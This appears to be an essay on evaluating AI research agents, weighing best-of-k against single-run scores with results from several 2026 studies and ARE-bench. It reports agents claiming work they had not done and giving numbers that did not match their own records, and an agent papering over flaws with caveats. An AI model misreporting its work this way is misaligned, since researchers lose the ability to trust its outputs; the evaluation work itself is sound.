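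The study had two pilot runs, two main runs, and a fifth run that repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The fifth run reproduced nearly all the same failures. Each main result is therefore a single-run score. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper one time in five would fail both main runs 64% of the time, so the study can't rule out occasional success. But the low grades and the similar mistakes across runs make frequent success unlikely.

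The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, either of which could have made them harsher. But the alternative, anonymous peer review, has a worse problem for this purpose. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. The developer is then reporting a best-of-k score without disclosing k. If reviewers mistakenly accept 10% of poor papers, a developer who submits ten poor papers has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance.

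A larger study reached a similar result. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. For each paper, a scientist chose the direction and set the conditions for a good follow-up. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed a test of integrity, most often because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records. GPT-6 Astra did best on this test, passing with 11 of its 15 submissions.

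Astra was also the judge, which may have biased the scores towards its own work. But the automated judging took only 63 hours, about 3% of the 1,943 hours it took to produce the submissions. So checking an idea can take less time than doing the work if an expert can state in advance what a good answer must show. That preparation also takes expert time. The scientists made 112 edits to the drafts of the tasks and conditions.

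Zero successes in 135 attempts is strong evidence against relying on a single run, but weaker evidence against taking the best of 16. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance of about 2% would still be consistent with the result. At that rate, 16 attempts would produce at least one success 30% of the time. Someone would still have to find the success among up to 15 failures, most of which would probably include false claims.

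### Requests from real projects

Most researchers ask an agent to fix a script, add a table or plan the next experiment, rather than write a whole paper. ARE-bench tests agents on requests like these. Lin and colleagues recruited researchers who already worked with agents and turned 75 moments from their projects into tasks. The agent gets the request, a summary of earlier decisions that still apply, and the project's files as they were at the time, including old drafts and failed attempts.

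Each of seven models did every task three times. A judge based on the language model GLM-5.3 marked each delivery against a checklist of about 16 items, and a run succeeded only if it met them all. The reported score is the mean over the three rounds, which makes it a single-run score:

| Model | All items met | Average share of items met | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66.2% | 92.7% | $2.17 |
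| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.9% | 90.2% | $5.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.6% | 89.3% | $0.53 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7% | 86.7% | $0.20 |

The other three models succeeded in 26% to 38% of runs. One of them, Qwen3.8-Max, succeeded in 37.8% of runs on ARE-bench, but its developer reports a score of 93.0% on a benchmark that grades research code without running it. The choice of task can evidently matter as much as the choice between best-of-k and single-run scores.

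Of GPT-6.1 Sol's 76 failed runs, 47 missed only one or two items. A researcher could find these easy to correct, but would have to notice them first. When Lin and colleagues checked only the instructions for the delivery and general professional standards, three of the models met about 69% of requests. When they also checked earlier decisions and the project's own materials, success fell to between 28% and 40%. An outside reviewer would easily miss the additional errors, but the researcher who made the earlier decisions might notice them.

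The strict score is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of items, independently of each other, about 15% of perfect deliveries would count as failures. Lin and colleagues compared two other AI judges, which agreed on 93% of items, although one was much stricter than the other. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so it is more reliable than the exact success rates.

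The cost of checking can change which model is cheaper. Suppose a researcher runs each task once, checks every delivery and keeps the successful ones. If checking were free, each success would cost $0.65 with GLM-5.3-Flash and $3.28 with GPT-6.1 Sol. But GLM-5.3-Flash produces more than twice as many failures per success, and the researcher has to check those too. Sol becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $1.50, which is 36 seconds of work at $150 an hour. If each check takes eight minutes and so costs $20, a success costs $66 with GLM-5.3-Flash and $33 with Sol. For work that people must read, a high single-run score usually matters more than a low price per attempt.

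### An upper bound or a forecast

Evaluators who prefer best-of-k scores mainly want to know what a well-funded actor, such as a company or state trying to automate AI research, could achieve. Such an actor can pay for many runs and for checks that are too expensive for an ordinary user. If a safety test understates what such an actor can do, people may prepare too late, while overstating it mostly leads to unnecessary precautions. On this view, Google DeepMind was right to compare a best-of-16 score with its alert threshold. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues extended their deadline to see the most the agents could do.

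People who prefer single-run scores want to predict ordinary use, in which a researcher makes a request, gets one result and has to decide whether to trust it. Garikaparthi and colleagues, who report both scores, say that their agent's best runs don't represent its typical behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. If this holds for research tasks, a better model could raise the best-of-k score by more than the single-run score.

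Supporters of best-of-k can reply that ordinary use will change. Researchers already repeat failed requests, and software could make several attempts and show only the best. Better verifiers (programs or models that check results) would bring the user closer to the upper bound. In the example with a cost of 0.02, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the best number of attempts to seven and their net value from 0.37 to 0.53, close to the 0.57 available with a perfect check. Lowering the cost to 0.002 while ρ stays at 0.5 has a similar effect, raising the best number of attempts to about 30 and their net value to 0.55.

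This is a good argument for work that a program can check. It is weaker for open-ended research, because cheaper computing doesn't reduce the expert time that each attempt requires. A good verifier also can't help if every attempt is bad. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the experts later found, and the agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agent needed to redesign its experiments, but it added caveats instead. Picking the best of those drafts would still have produced a paper that the experts rejected.

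Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in these reviews, because a model that judges research better than it writes it could help train better researchers. But they had no good papers to test the reviewers on, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate, even though it would be useless for choosing between attempts. The reviewers also disagreed. The most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent gave that verdict too much weight.

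Supporters of single-run scores can also reply that a better verifier improves single runs, because the agent can use it to correct its work before submitting. Evaluators could then include the verifier in the agent's scaffold and measure the improvement directly, instead of inferring it from a best-of-k score. If the verifier works, the self-selected score will approach the oracle score on the same runs. Reporting both would show how close they are.

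For risk assessment, best-of-k is the better choice, provided that evaluators also test longer runs and better scaffolds and don't treat the result as a true maximum. For daily use, the single-run score is the better default, but the self-selected score should replace it where users make several attempts. A safety assessment may need both kinds of score, because an actor looking for a rare success among many plausible failures has to tell them apart just as other users do, though with more money to spend on checking.

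Neither figure measures how much an agent helps a person who steers it. That help may be large even when the agent fails alone. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that AI capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's work on AI research at Anthropic. An agent that can do all the engineering but can't tell a good experiment from a bad one would score near zero in Kirgis and colleagues' test, but it could still save weeks for a researcher who supplies that judgement.
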